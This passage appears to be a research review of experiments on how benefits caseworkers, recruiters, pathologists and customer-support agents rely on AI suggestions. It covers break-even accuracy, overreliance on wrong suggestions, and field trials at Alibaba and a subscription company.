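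Caseworkers were no better at noticing wrong suggestions on easy questions than on medium ones, even though people who know a rule should notice when a suggestion contradicts it. After a wrong suggestion, they got about 40% as many easy questions right as unaided caseworkers did, and about 41% as many medium ones. Gosciak and colleagues suggest that caseworkers may not be confident enough in their own knowledge to override the chatbot.

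The figures for easy questions are much less certain than the rest because there were only four such questions. The way the researchers defined difficulty also exaggerates the contrast between easy and hard questions. They first used experts' ratings, but these didn't match what caseworkers found hard, so after the test they regrouped most questions by how well the control group had done. Some questions had only a handful of unaided answers, so a few lucky guesses could make a medium question look easy and overstate both its unaided accuracy and the harm from a wrong suggestion. The regrouping also makes the break-even accuracy for hard questions too low. The 17% in the table is below the 20–25% that random guessing would achieve, so it is not a suitable target for operators.

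The three questions that every caseworker answered don't have this problem, because the researchers chose them before the test. Unaided caseworkers got 58% of them right, and break-even accuracy was 59%. This supports the general pattern, even if the 81% for easy questions is a rough guess.

Wrong suggestions were particularly hard to resist when the answer depended on the client's circumstances. On the four questions of this kind, caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion were right only 7% of the time, compared with 33% for those working unaided. Break-even accuracy was 43%, about 10 points above unaided accuracy. Four questions are again too few for a precise estimate, but the problem is familiar in support. A suggestion can describe the refund policy correctly and still be wrong for a customer whose order is a week too old, so the agent has to check it against both the policy and the account.

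Most routine support requests are probably more like the easy questions than the hard ones. Suppose agents get 90% of password resets right unaided and follow 55% of suggestions, whether or not they are correct. A model with 85% accuracy would then lower the agents' accuracy by almost 3 points, whereas the fitted line predicts that the same model would raise the caseworkers' scores on the whole test by 21 points.

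### What caseworkers thought of their chatbots

After the test, caseworkers estimated how many of the suggestions had been correct. Their estimates averaged 76% and had almost no correlation (0.04) with the chatbots' true accuracy. Caseworkers whose chatbot had been wrong on almost half of the questions rated it about as highly as those whose chatbot had made no mistakes.

Caseworkers said they had used about 70% of the suggestions. In the recorded answers, their rate of agreement did not differ significantly between weaker and stronger chatbots, or between the beginning and end of the test. Each caseworker's past rate of agreement was a better predictor. A caseworker who had so far agreed with her chatbot 10 percentage points more often than another was about 7 points more likely to agree with the next suggestion.

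(The 70% is compatible with the 54% estimated above. Agreement includes cases in which a caseworker would have chosen the suggested answer anyway, whereas the 54% counts only answers that the suggestion determined.)

Caseworkers used roughly the share of suggestions that they believed to be correct. Bartlett and McCarley's participants did something similar in the dot task. A caseworker who thought her chatbot was right 76% of the time, and knew she would get only half the questions right alone, should have copied nearly every suggestion. Some caseworkers may also have overestimated their own knowledge.

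Among caseworkers whose chatbots were equally accurate, those who rated theirs 10 points higher scored almost 3 points higher. Gosciak and colleagues explain that even the least accurate chatbot was about as good as an unaided caseworker, so following more suggestions usually helped. Thinking highly of the model would be harmful for experienced agents who are more accurate than it is.

The test apparently gave no feedback on answers, so caseworkers had little chance to learn how good their chatbot was. This was even harder for those with the best chatbots, because a caseworker who saw only one wrong suggestion saw it at question 43 or 44, after dozens of correct ones. Support agents get some feedback when customers object or come back, but it often comes late and may reach a colleague instead.

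### No clear effect on time

Caseworkers took about as long with suggestions as without them. Gosciak and colleagues report 37 seconds per question with suggestions and 38 without, using the median at each point in the test. Taking the median for each caseworker instead reverses the order, with 39 seconds for those who saw suggestions and 37 for those who didn't. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about 6 seconds faster with suggestions to about 10 seconds slower. The experiment therefore can't show how accurate suggestions must be before they save time.

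The design also limited how much time suggestions could save. Caseworkers clicked on an answer instead of typing one, and they weren't supposed to look anything up. A suggestion could therefore shorten only the time they spent deciding, and it gave them more to read.

The text also appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing it. Caseworkers could skip this effect but did so on only 13% of questions. Some may have read the answer options while they waited, in which case the delay added little to their times. The times might have been somewhat shorter if the suggestions had appeared instantly, but they would have been longer with a real chatbot because someone would have had to type the question.

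Suggestions may have helped caseworkers who were getting tired. Over the 45 questions, accuracy fell by roughly 13 points among unaided caseworkers and rose by about 4 points among those with suggestions. But suggestions didn't clearly make the test feel easier. Of the caseworkers with suggestions, 56% reported high or very high mental effort, compared with 61% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance.

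### How closely the test resembles support work

Some caseworkers may not have been paying full attention. Halfway through, one question told them to choose an option they would not otherwise have picked, and 37% did not choose it. Gosciak and colleagues kept these people in the main analysis because caseworkers are often distracted at work too. Leaving them out changes the results little. The remaining caseworkers got 39% of the 35 questions right unaided, 73% after a correct suggestion and 21% after a wrong one, so break-even accuracy is 35%. Those who read the instructions carefully were hardly better at resisting wrong suggestions, which suggests that carelessness was not the main reason caseworkers followed wrong suggestions.

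Answering multiple-choice questions is in some ways easier than support work, because the correct answer is always on the screen and a caseworker who rejects the suggestion has only three or four other options. A support agent who rejects a suggested reply has to find the answer and write it herself, so her unaided accuracy on an unfamiliar problem may be lower. That would lower the break-even accuracy too. Multiple choice also excludes partly correct suggestions.

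The experiment also had no live clients. A real client can mention a missing fact or object to an answer that makes no sense, which gives the caseworker another chance to catch an error. But the caseworker also has less time to think while a client waits.

Gosciak and colleagues picked the most plausible wrong answers, which probably made errors harder to detect than those of the models they used, and the most helpful correct answers, which probably increased the benefit of correct suggestions. Both c − b and b − w may therefore be larger than they would be with the models' unselected output, and the estimate of break-even accuracy could be too high or too low.

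A chatbot's accuracy on real questions is also hard to predict from a single test score. Nava's chatbot got 85% of the study's questions right in multiple-choice form but only 76% when it had to give free-form answers, often because it focused on irrelevant details. On the fitted line, those scores correspond to gains of about 21 and 16 points.

Open questions remain difficult for newer models. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* tests them on 459 SNAP scenarios from many states, and lets them search the web and ask a simulated applicant for more information. As of October 12, 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 77%. It took an average of 30 minutes per question, which is far too long for a live conversation. The models that took little more than a minute scored between 45% and 52%. The benchmark differs too much from the caseworkers' test for a direct comparison, but it suggests that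 general-purpose models are still some way below the 96–100% band on open SNAP questions. More than half of the caseworkers with suggestions were in that band.

In the experiment, a suggestion appeared with every question, whereas caseworkers using Nava's real chatbot had to ask for one. *Evaluating a GenAI-powered assistive chatbot for caseworkers*, by Chen, Esposito and colleagues, describes a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers in Los Angeles County. About 65% of those with access used the chatbot, sending an average of 14 prompts each, and use declined over time. At about one prompt a week, even a very accurate chatbot can change only a small share of the answers that clients receive. Support tools that show suggestions automatically, as the experiment did, expose agents more to both the gains from correct suggestions and the errors from incorrect ones.

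## Experiments on whether people rely less on suggestions that are often wrong

If a software update makes a support tool wrong on 30% of its suggestions instead of 10%, agents might notice the errors, lose trust and start checking or ignoring suggestions, which would limit how many errors they accept. Or they might carry on as before, because checking takes time and they rarely find out which suggestions were wrong. If they accept half of the wrong suggestions both before and after the update, accepted errors rise from 5 to 15 per 100 suggestions. To keep the number at 5, they would have to accept only a sixth of the wrong suggestions after the update.

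The benefits caseworkers agreed with weak chatbots about as often as with strong ones, but they apparently got no feedback on their answers. People with better information do reduce their trust somewhat, though usually by less than the errors justify.

### Losing trust after seeing errors

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which people stopped using simple algorithms after seeing even minor mistakes, and judged an algorithm more harshly than a human adviser. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion. Berkeley Dietvorst and two colleagues, who described it in 2015, reported in 2018 that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. Agents may therefore tolerate more errors in suggested replies, which they can edit, than in actions they can only approve or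 refuse.

Much of this research used tools that chose between a few options, but Anthis and colleagues tested a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. They had 577 American adults watch it attempt ten diagrams, and arranged for one, three or five to fail. The failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants guessed each result before seeing it, and earned 10 cents for a correct guess. They then bid for the chance to use the tool, knowing that they would earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

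The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Bids fell by only about a fifth, while the tool's success rate fell from 90% to 50%. A chance to win 50 cents is worth 45 cents on average at a 90% success rate and 25 cents at 50%, so participants undervalued the best tool far more than the worst one.

Some participants may have doubted their own ability to write the instructions. But if that doubt had lowered all bids by the same proportion, the bid after five errors would have been about 15 cents. Conditions were also unusually good for learning, because participants saw every result immediately and then got a summary. Support agents seldom have such clear evidence, so they may adjust even less.

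People bid about the same whether the tool had made errors on simple diagrams (23 cents) or complex ones (25 cents), and the difference could be due to chance. Errors on simple diagrams lowered people's expectations of AI slightly more than errors on complex ones. Similarly, a support agent who sees a tool fail on a simple request, such as a password reset, may think less of the tool but use it just as much.

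Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, observed larger changes in a trivia tournament. Nine teams, with 23 experienced players in total, chose AI teammates from 16 systems with accuracies between 30% and 80%. In one part of the game, an AI could answer without anyone reviewing its answer first. A wrong answer could cost the team five points and barred the team from the rest of the question, so teams could mute an AI for the rest of the game. In one match, a question began with a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, and an AI answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

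An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether its team would mute it. Muting improved the scores of eight of the nine teams, which achieved 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. But 73% of muting decisions came later than ideal, by which time the AI may already have lost the team points. That standard is rather harsh, since a team has to see some errors before it can know that an AI is unreliable.

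In the other part of the game, teams gave their own answer, saw suggestions from two AIs, and then gave a final answer. They missed correct suggestions in 3.9% of opportunities and abandoned a right answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7%. Muted AIs still made suggestions in this part, so a team could stop an AI from answering on its own and still use its suggestions. Similarly, an operator could require agents to approve a tool's refunds but let it look up orders automatically.

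### Following wrong suggestions despite a warning

Telling people that a tool makes mistakes doesn't necessarily make them check it. In *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), 56 students searched a room for one of 48 objects made of toy blocks. They wore a headset that showed an arrow pointing to the target, a map marking its position, a picture of it, or no cue. For half of the students, the cues were always right. The researchers warned the other half that the cues might not be reliable. On 17% of these students' trials, a similar object had replaced the target, so the arrow and map led to the wrong object. The correct response was to report that the target was missing.

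| | Arrow | Picture |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses when the target was there | 89% | 80% |
| Correct responses when a lookalike had replaced it | 13% | 43% |
| Break-even accuracy, with 65% correct unaided | 68% | 59% |

The warned students took about as long overall as students whose cues were always right, so the warning does not seem to have made them more careful in general. But they slowed down on trials with a lookalike, which suggests that they sometimes hesitated before accepting it.

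Students were faster and more accurate with the arrow when it was right, but made many more errors when it was wrong. The last row of the table uses the earlier formula for correctness and shows that the arrow has to be right more often than the picture to improve correctness. By the same figures, the arrow produces more correct responses than the picture only if the cues are right more than about 77% of the time. These thresholds are rough because each student saw only two lookalikes with each kind of cue.

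Students took longer with the picture than with no cue, which is a disadvantage that matters in support, but the picture also gave them something to compare with the object in front of them. A quoted policy passage is more like the picture, while a finished reply that an agent can send with one click is more like the arrow.

Experts also follow wrong suggestions, even after reaching the right answer on their own. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the task with an AI's estimates on screen. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, half of the images had a time limit of 10 seconds each.

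The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, because 25% is the minimum for one kind of genetic test. In 38 of the 560 assessments with AI, or about 7%, an expert switched from a correct estimate to an incorrect one after seeing a wrong suggestion. In another 29, an expert switched from an incorrect estimate to a correct one after seeing a correct suggestion. By this measure, the suggestions did slightly more harm than good, although they brought the experts' estimates closer to the true percentages on average.

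The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong, so the rate must be higher among cases where the AI could have misled the expert. However, some experts would probably have changed their estimates after two weeks anyway, and the study had no group that repeated the task without AI.

Time pressure didn't make these switches more common, with 19 in the 280 assessments with a countdown and 19 in the 280 without one. The resulting errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 percentage points instead of 19.4, but with so few cases and such widely varying errors, that difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that experts relied more on the AI under time pressure is stronger. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the suggestion) to 1 (adopting it completely), they averaged 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it,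 a statistically significant difference.

These experts relied less on bad suggestions than on good ones, but the bad suggestions still moved their estimates in the wrong direction. Similarly, an agent who doubts a suggested $90 refund may still settle on $60 when the customer is entitled to $40.

### Whether better suggestions make people less careful

If people check less as suggestions improve, a more accurate tool could lead to worse decisions. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua uses a simple model to show how. In the model, a worker can guarantee the right answer by checking, but checking takes effort, so she does it only if she still has enough doubt after seeing the AI's suggestion.

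Suppose a person earns 1 point for a correct decision and loses 0.2 points for checking a suggestion. If a suggestion has a 79% chance of being right, she checks it and always decides correctly. If the chance is 81%, accepting it unchecked earns her slightly more on average, so she accepts it and is wrong 19% of the time. In this model, people make no mistakes with a useless AI, because they always check its suggestions, or with a perfect one, because its suggestions are always right. They make mistakes only when the AI is right more than 80% but less than 100% of the time.

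The model exaggerates the problem by assuming that checking always finds the right answer. Dell'Acqua points out that if checking is less reliable, people do best with the most accurate AI, but their decisions can still get worse as accuracy rises over part of the range. The model's assumption may be reasonable for a support agent who can open the payment record, but it isn't for one who has only her memory of the refund policy.

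To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and decide which applicants had enough mathematical ability for an interview. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters worked either without AI or with an AI that was about 75%, about 85% or 100% accurate, and the instructions stated its accuracy. They reviewed the first four applications unaided and the next eight with their AI, and after each of these 12 decisions they learned whether they had been right. The results come from the last 32 applications, on which they received no feedback.

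| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Score weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

(The figures for recruiters with AI add the estimated effect of each AI to the average without one.)

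The clearest result is that recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent about 10 seconds longer on each application than any other group. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the weaker AI made people slower, rather than the better AI making them lazy, as the result is usually interpreted. Recruiters with the weaker AI may have taken longer because they were checking its recommendations as well as judging the applications. The extra time shrank from about 12 seconds in the first half of the 32 applications to 8 in the second. The number of clicks, which Dell'Acqua used as a measure of effort, did not differ significantly between the groups.

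There is much less evidence that the weaker AI led to better decisions. The difference in correct decisions was 1 percentage point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The weaker AI had a clearer advantage on the score weighted by confidence, but the p-value was still 0.06, or 0.05 after adjusting for experience and initial accuracy.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this advantage would appear in a repeat of the experiment, but is more confident about the effect on time. He also notes that, besides giving different accuracy figures, the instructions described the better AI as performing "very well" with "a few" mistakes and the weaker one as performing "well" with "some" mistakes. This wording could have affected how carefully recruiters worked. If it did, an operator might get the same vigilance from an accurate tool by describing it more modestly.

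His most practical objection is that the 85% accurate AI would have scored about 10 points higher than either group if nobody had overridden it. Recruiters with this AI did worse than the AI because they rejected too many of its correct recommendations. Greater vigilance would have helped only if it made them better at spotting incorrect ones.

The figures for following recommendations are also hard to reconcile with the other results. A recruiter who ignored the 75% accurate AI and was right 72% of the time would still agree with it on about 61% of applications if their errors were independent, but the reported figure is 53%. If that figure measures agreement, recruiters must have rejected about 95% of the AI's wrong recommendations to reach 75.4% accuracy, which is hard to believe. It may measure something else, so we can't use it to work out how many wrong recommendations recruiters accepted.

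Another experiment often cited for the same effect involved consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, says they designed one task so that the AI would get it wrong. Consultants were right 84% of the time without AI and 60–70% of the time with it. Mollick's explanation is that the AI was so powerful that consultants stopped paying attention. But the results he describes don't include a weaker AI for comparison, so they show that wrong suggestions did harm, not that a better AI made the harm worse.

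There are still good reasons to think a more accurate tool's errors are harder to catch. People who rarely find an error have less reason to look for one. The remaining errors may also be subtler, because a better model gets the obvious cases right. Dell'Acqua described both AIs' mistakes as close calls in the instructions, and Warden and colleagues' wrong cues pointed to objects that looked like the target. An agent will probably notice a reply about the wrong product but miss one that cites last year's returns policy.

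The data only partly support the idea that people rely less on suggestions that are often wrong. Desmond and colleagues' crowdworkers accepted a larger share of wrong labels from the stronger model, and in the alarm studies Schuler pooled, people checked less as alerts became more reliable. But the caseworkers showed no such pattern. Warden and colleagues cite research on both sides, and their own experiment can't settle the question because the students with perfect cues had no errors to catch.

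Even if people catch a smaller share of a better tool's errors, they may still accept fewer errors in total. When accuracy rises from 75% to 85%, wrong suggestions fall from 25 to 15 per 100. The share of wrong suggestions that people accept would have to rise by two-thirds to cancel that improvement. If accuracy rose from 85% to 95%, that share would have to triple. The increase among Desmond and colleagues' crowdworkers was large enough to outweigh the improvement in the model, but an operator can't assume this will happen. Deliberately choosing a worse model would sacrifice correct suggestions for an uncertain gain in vigilance.

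### What makes people check

People can lower their trust in a tool because of its errors only if they notice them. Everyone at the trivia table heard the Willy Wonka answer and soon learned that it was wrong. A support agent notices a wrong suggestion immediately if it contradicts the customer's message, but may never find out that a plausible policy was out of date. She will therefore judge the tool mainly by its obvious errors, and if it makes few of those, it can seem reliable even if it makes many subtle ones.

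Feedback helps people learn both when and how much to trust a tool. Gor and colleagues' teams got scores throughout the tournament, and their error rate on questions with suggestions fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. Some of that improvement may have come from practice at working together. Dell'Acqua's recruiters got no feedback on the last 32 applications, and the benefit of the weaker AI was about the same in the second half as in the first. However, the paper's abstract describes those recruiters as learning and improving.

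Feedback is less useful if people treat an AI's agreement with them as proof that they are right. When a trivia team's wrong answer matched one AI's suggestion and the other AI had the right answer, the team failed to switch to the right answer 64.5% of the time. A support tool that repeats an agent's mistake can mislead the agent in the same way.

More experienced people tend to rely less on suggestions, whether or not the suggestions are right. Rosbach and colleagues divided experts into four bands of experience and found that reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up, on the scale from 0 to 1. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, the perfect AI improved results by 11 points for recruiters with more experience and 17 points for those with less. The more experienced recruiters appeared to gain more from the 75% accurate AI, but that difference could be due to chance. Experience can also make people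 stubborn. Gor and colleagues found that strong teams were particularly likely to stick with a wrong answer once an AI had confirmed it. When new and experienced agents use the same tool, the new ones are therefore more likely to rely on it too much and the experienced ones too little.

Confidence is a less reliable sign that someone depends little on the AI. Experts who were more confident when working alone relied on the AI slightly less, but those who were more confident while using it relied on it more. Support agents who say they are sure of an answer after seeing a suggestion may therefore be the ones who followed it most closely.

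In *When humans stop thinking*, Le and Kunz studied workload and accountability together in customer service tasks. They ran six online experiments with 1,370 people on what they call AI complacency, when employees choose not to check AI output even when it contains errors. They told some participants to check everything thoroughly and justify their decisions to a manager, and told others that a basic check was enough and that no manager would review their work. Participants then decided whether to use the AI's output.

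In one experiment, 160 retail workers reviewed an AI's summary of customer feedback, which reported that customers liked the colour options although no review had mentioned colours. People who felt less accountable were more complacent, though how accountable they felt explained only about 6% of the variation in complacency. More complacent people were more likely to accept the summary. Years of retail work made no significant difference, perhaps because spotting the error took careful reading but no special knowledge.

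In another experiment, 279 people handled a refund for a customer who had reported a missing charger, and the AI's refund request left the charger out. The link between feeling unaccountable and complacency was statistically significant only when participants had both a detailed procedure to follow and several other urgent tasks. This fits the warning-aid experiments, in which busy pilots depended most on bad alerts. It also suggests that a manager's review matters most on difficult cases during busy periods, when managers have the least time for it.

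Le and Kunz also found, in an experiment with a car dealer's promotional email, that people who felt less accountable were more complacent but no more inclined to defer to the AI as an expert. Distrust alone may therefore not be enough to make people check an AI's work. An agent who knows that a tool is often wrong may still send its replies unchecked if customers are waiting and she doesn't expect anyone to ask her about them.

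These experiments show more about attitudes than about behaviour at work. Participants were mostly playing a role, with no real customer to harm and no job to lose. The main analyses use how accountable participants said they felt rather than comparing the randomly assigned groups, and those answers may partly reflect how conscientious participants already were. Because the researchers didn't vary how often the AI was wrong, the results can't show whether accountable employees adjust better to a tool that is often wrong.

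Whether people accept wrong suggestions may also depend on what they are accountable for. In the last experiment, participants handled a warranty claim for a television. A diagnostic report pointed to a possible internal defect, but the AI's letter blamed the customer's power supply. The researchers told some participants that they would be evaluated on following the claims procedure, and others that they would be evaluated on the result, including the customer's satisfaction. Complacent people were more prone to accept the AI's error when evaluated on procedure, but not when evaluated on the result. A support centre that scores agents on following the script, without checking whether customers got the right refund, is closer to the procedure condition.

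## Randomised field experiments in customer support

In field experiments, support agents serve real customers, and their ratings and pay may depend on how they treat those customers. Researchers have run three large randomised experiments with AI in live support chats, two at Alibaba and one at a food subscription company. In the earlier Alibaba experiment and the one at the food company, the AI gave agents suggestions. In the later Alibaba experiment, the AI answered customers itself and agents took over when problems arose.

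The experiments measured how AI of a fixed quality affected agents and customers. None of them varied how often the AI was wrong, so they can't show where break-even accuracy lies. The earlier Alibaba experiment also has a rough measure of whether each suggestion was right.

### New agents at Alibaba

From 23 January to 19 February 2024, Alibaba tested an AI assistant in an experiment with 5,940 support agents at Taobao, its main shopping site. All had less than a year's experience, with an average of about four months. Alibaba gave the assistant to 2,895 of them, chosen at random. Ni and colleagues compared the two groups before and during the test, using 2.56 million chats over eight weeks.

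The assistant proposed a diagnosis, such as a question about the progress of an exchange, and a solution, such as speeding up the exchange. Both groups already had the customer's order history and a searchable library of standard replies on screen, so the experiment measures the effect of adding suggestions to those tools. Agents with nothing else to consult might gain more.

Agents with the assistant used a suggestion in only 21.5% of chats, sending it unchanged in 17.1% and editing it first in 4.4%. About 18% of these agents never used a suggestion, while 6% used one in every chat. Use grew over the four weeks, mainly because agents sent more suggestions unchanged. Ni and colleagues attribute the growth to familiarity, but agents may also have been checking suggestions less.

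### The effect of access and the effect of use

Agents ignored most suggestions, so having the assistant had a much smaller effect than using it. Ni and colleagues measured the effect of access by comparing all agents who had the assistant, whether or not they used it, with all who didn't have it. The effect of use is harder to measure because agents chose when to use a suggestion. For example, agents with lower ratings used more suggestions, so comparing chats with and without a used suggestion could make the assistant look worse than it was.

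The researchers instead divided the effect of access by the increase in use that access produced. On an average day, access raised the share of chats in which an agent used a suggestion by 25.4 percentage points. It lowered the log of the time agents took to identify the customer's issue by 0.082. Dividing 0.082 by 0.254 gives 0.323, which corresponds to a 27.6% reduction in time.

| Outcome | Effect of access | Effect of use |
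|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the issue | −7.9% | −27.6% |
| Chat duration | −1.1% | −4.1% |
| Customer rating (1 to 5) | +0.04 | +0.18 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 points | −5.4 points |
| Customers returning within three days | No change | No change |

Agents took about 36 seconds on average to identify an issue, and using a suggestion saved about 10 seconds at that stage. It saved about 19 seconds over the whole chat (95% confidence interval about 1 to 36 seconds). Access to suggestions saved about 5 seconds per chat.

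The division assumes that the assistant affects a chat only if the agent uses a suggestion. But agents also spend time reading suggestions they reject, and sometimes benefit from a suggested diagnosis that they put in their own words. The method attributes both effects to chats with recorded use. Ni and colleagues checked the agents who never used a suggestion and found no significant change in their times or ratings. This gives the assumption some support, though some of these agents may have stopped looking at the suggestions.

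Repeat contacts matter because chat duration leaves out time spent fixing mistakes later. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of access on repeat contacts is roughly 0.4 percentage points either way. Even a 0.4-point increase would add less than 2 seconds of repeat chat per original chat, compared with the 5 seconds saved. So on average, the assistant probably saved time rather than moving the work into later chats. These figures exclude repairs that don't involve the customer, such as another employee reversing a refund.

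Ni and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement in repeat contacts to Alibaba's rules on what agents may offer customers. The assistant could help agents reach the permitted solution sooner, but it couldn't improve that solution.

Agents seem to have saved little time on typing, since the time they spent in the message box did not change detectably. They replied sooner, mainly at the start of the chat and near the end, when they were confirming that the problem was solved. This fits the typing experiments, in which people with a full keyboard gained little from suggestions that only saved keystrokes.

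When agents used suggestions, customers also sent more short replies such as "yes" and "thanks", wrote shorter messages and uploaded fewer pictures. If the diagnosis was right, customers had less to explain. But a picture of a damaged item is also evidence, so agents may have been settling cases with less evidence. The rate of repeat contacts was unchanged, which gives no sign that this did harm on average.

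### Whether agents used the right suggestions

At the end of each chat, the agent records what it was about, usually a refund, a shipping fee, an exchange, a replacement shipment or a repair. Ni and colleagues used keywords to assign each suggestion to one of these categories, and counted a match if the agent had recorded the same one.

Agents used 22.8% of matching suggestions and 19.1% of non-matching ones. If matching suggestions were correct and non-matching ones wrong, agents would have avoided 81% of the wrong suggestions but also passed up 77% of the correct ones. They would have seriously underrelied on the suggestions and been only slightly able to tell good ones from bad.

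The published comparison of match rates gives only differences between groups of agents, but the overall rate can be estimated from how often agents used suggestions. They used 22.8% of the suggestions that matched, 19.1% of those that didn't, and 21.5% of all suggestions. If these figures cover the same chats, about two-thirds of all suggestions matched. Among the suggestions that agents used, the match rate was only about 4 percentage points higher.

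The two-thirds figure is a poor estimate of suggestion accuracy. Agents recorded about 77% of their chats as refunds, so an assistant that always suggested a refund would have matched more often than the real one did. The measure also counts many generic suggestions as mismatches, including "How may I help you?" when the customer has been in touch before, though sending that line is hardly a mistake. A suggestion that promises a refund to a customer who isn't entitled to one counts as a match if the agent records the chat as a refund.

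As with any score based on agents who saw the suggestions, a wrong suggestion can also count as a match, here if the agent accepts it and records the issue it named. The difference between 22.8% and 19.1% would appear even if agents used correct and wrong suggestions equally often, provided they recorded the suggested category in only about one in seven cases where they had used a wrong one.

So agents may have been unable to spot wrong suggestions. But if many of the non-matching suggestions they used were harmless greetings, they may have been better at it than the figures imply.

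Agents in the experiment took between 6.1 and 7.7 seconds on average to decide about a suggestion, depending on their skill group, which is slightly more than the 5 seconds that Howell and colleagues assumed in LivePerson's cost model. The main analysis of these times covers about 74,000 of the 544,000 chats that agents with the assistant handled, so it may leave out suggestions that agents dismissed at a glance.

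### Why top performers' ratings fell

Ni and colleagues divided agents into five equal groups by their customer ratings before the experiment. The lowest-rated agents appeared to gain most from the assistant, while the highest-rated became worse. The first four rows of the table show the effect of access to the assistant.

| | Lowest-rated fifth | Second fifth | Middle fifth | Fourth fifth | Highest-rated fifth |
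|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the issue | −6.4% | −10.4% | −10.9% | −7.1% | −3.9% |
| Chat duration | −5.7% | No clear change | −2.3% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Customer rating | +0.81 | +0.19 | +0.08 | No clear change | −0.28 |
| Customers returning within three days | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change | +0.9 points |
| Matching suggestions used | 40.4% | 26.7% | 23.1% | 19.1% | 19.7% |
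| Non-matching suggestions used | 37.0% | 22.6% | 19.7% | 16.0% | 15.5% |
| Time to decide about a suggestion | 7.7 s | 7.4 s | 6.1 s | 6.3 s | 6.4 s |

Larger gains for weaker agents are plausible, and weaker agents also gained more in an earlier rollout at a Fortune 500 company. Losses among the best agents are more surprising, especially since these "top performers" were fairly new to the job.

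Ni and colleagues think the assistant led top performers to switch between chats more. After a quick diagnosis, an agent may turn to another customer and leave the first one waiting. Top performers spent about 27% more time away from a chat when they used suggestions in it, although this estimate falls just short of conventional statistical significance. Their replies took 9% longer overall and 19% longer in the final stage. Half of their switches were to a chat whose issue they had yet to identify or solve. Customers were also 3.5 percentage points more likely to come back within ten minutes, which suggests some chats ended before the customer was finished.

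The researchers also tested four other explanations:

- **Worse suggestions.** Top performers might have received worse suggestions than other agents. But their match rate was only 0.6 points below that of the lowest-rated agents, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and their mix of issues was similar.
- **Overreliance.** Top performers might have followed bad suggestions too readily. But they used fewer suggestions than the lowest-rated agents (18.3% against 39.3%), and were about as selective between matching and non-matching ones.
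- **Slow decisions.** They might have spent too long considering suggestions, but they decided at least as quickly as the lowest-rated agents.
- **More work.** They might have received more chats, but neither their number of chats nor the number open at once differed significantly from that of top performers without the assistant.

Wrong suggestions may still do harm, despite the evidence against overreliance. In the benefits experiment, the gain from suggestions was roughly the share that people followed times the model's accuracy minus their own. Suppose the assistant diagnoses 67% of issues correctly, weak agents 50% and strong agents 90%. If weak agents follow 39% of suggestions and strong agents 18%, the weak agents' accuracy would rise by almost 7 points and the strong agents' would fall by about 4.

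Errors could also cause some of the delays that Ni and colleagues attribute to switching. An agent who begins with a wrong diagnosis may have to start over during the resolution stage, and a customer given the wrong answer may come straight back. It would help to know whether top performers' losses were concentrated in chats with non-matching suggestions, even though the match measure is flawed.

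Alibaba surveyed 834 agents five months after the experiment. About half of the 35 top-ranked agents who left comments raised concerns about the suggestions' accuracy. Of the top-ranked agents, 62% found the suggestions helpful, compared with 71% of those in the two lowest ranks. Two-thirds of all respondents said they tended to follow suggestions when they were busy, but in the experiment agents used fewer suggestions when they had more chats open.

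Part of the decline may also be regression to the mean. Agents with unusually high ratings one month tend to get lower ones the next, and those with unusually low ratings tend to improve, whether or not they have an assistant. Comparing agents in the same fifth with and without the assistant would remove this effect. But the published results list adjustments for each agent and each day, and none for each fifth's change over time, so the estimates may include it.

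There are two reasons to suspect that they do. First, the estimated effects are close to the raw before-and-after changes among agents with the assistant. The lowest-rated fifth rose from 2.18 to 2.98, a change of 0.80 compared with an estimated effect of 0.81, and the highest-rated fifth fell from 4.01 to 3.85. Second, the estimated effect of use for the lowest-rated fifth, 2.14 points, is implausibly large. It implies that an agent in this group who used a suggestion in every chat would go from about 2.2 to 4.3, above the average for the highest-rated fifth.

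The changes in switching and repeat contacts are harder to explain this way, since Ni and colleagues did not use them to form the groups. But both are related to ratings, so chance could have affected them too. This experiment does not yet justify taking suggestions away from the best agents. Operators still have good reason to check those agents' results separately, because the average across all agents can improve while the best agents' results get worse.

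### Faster replies at a subscription company

Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* summarises an experiment in which Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas followed 138 agents through more than 250,000 conversations over a year. The company began giving agents suggested replies in January 2021, on different dates for different agents, and the researchers compared agents who had suggestions with those still waiting for them. Agents' experience, speed and workload did not significantly predict their starting dates, according to *Web Appendices for Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*. The supplier didn't update its model during the experiment, so the results come from a single version of the AI.

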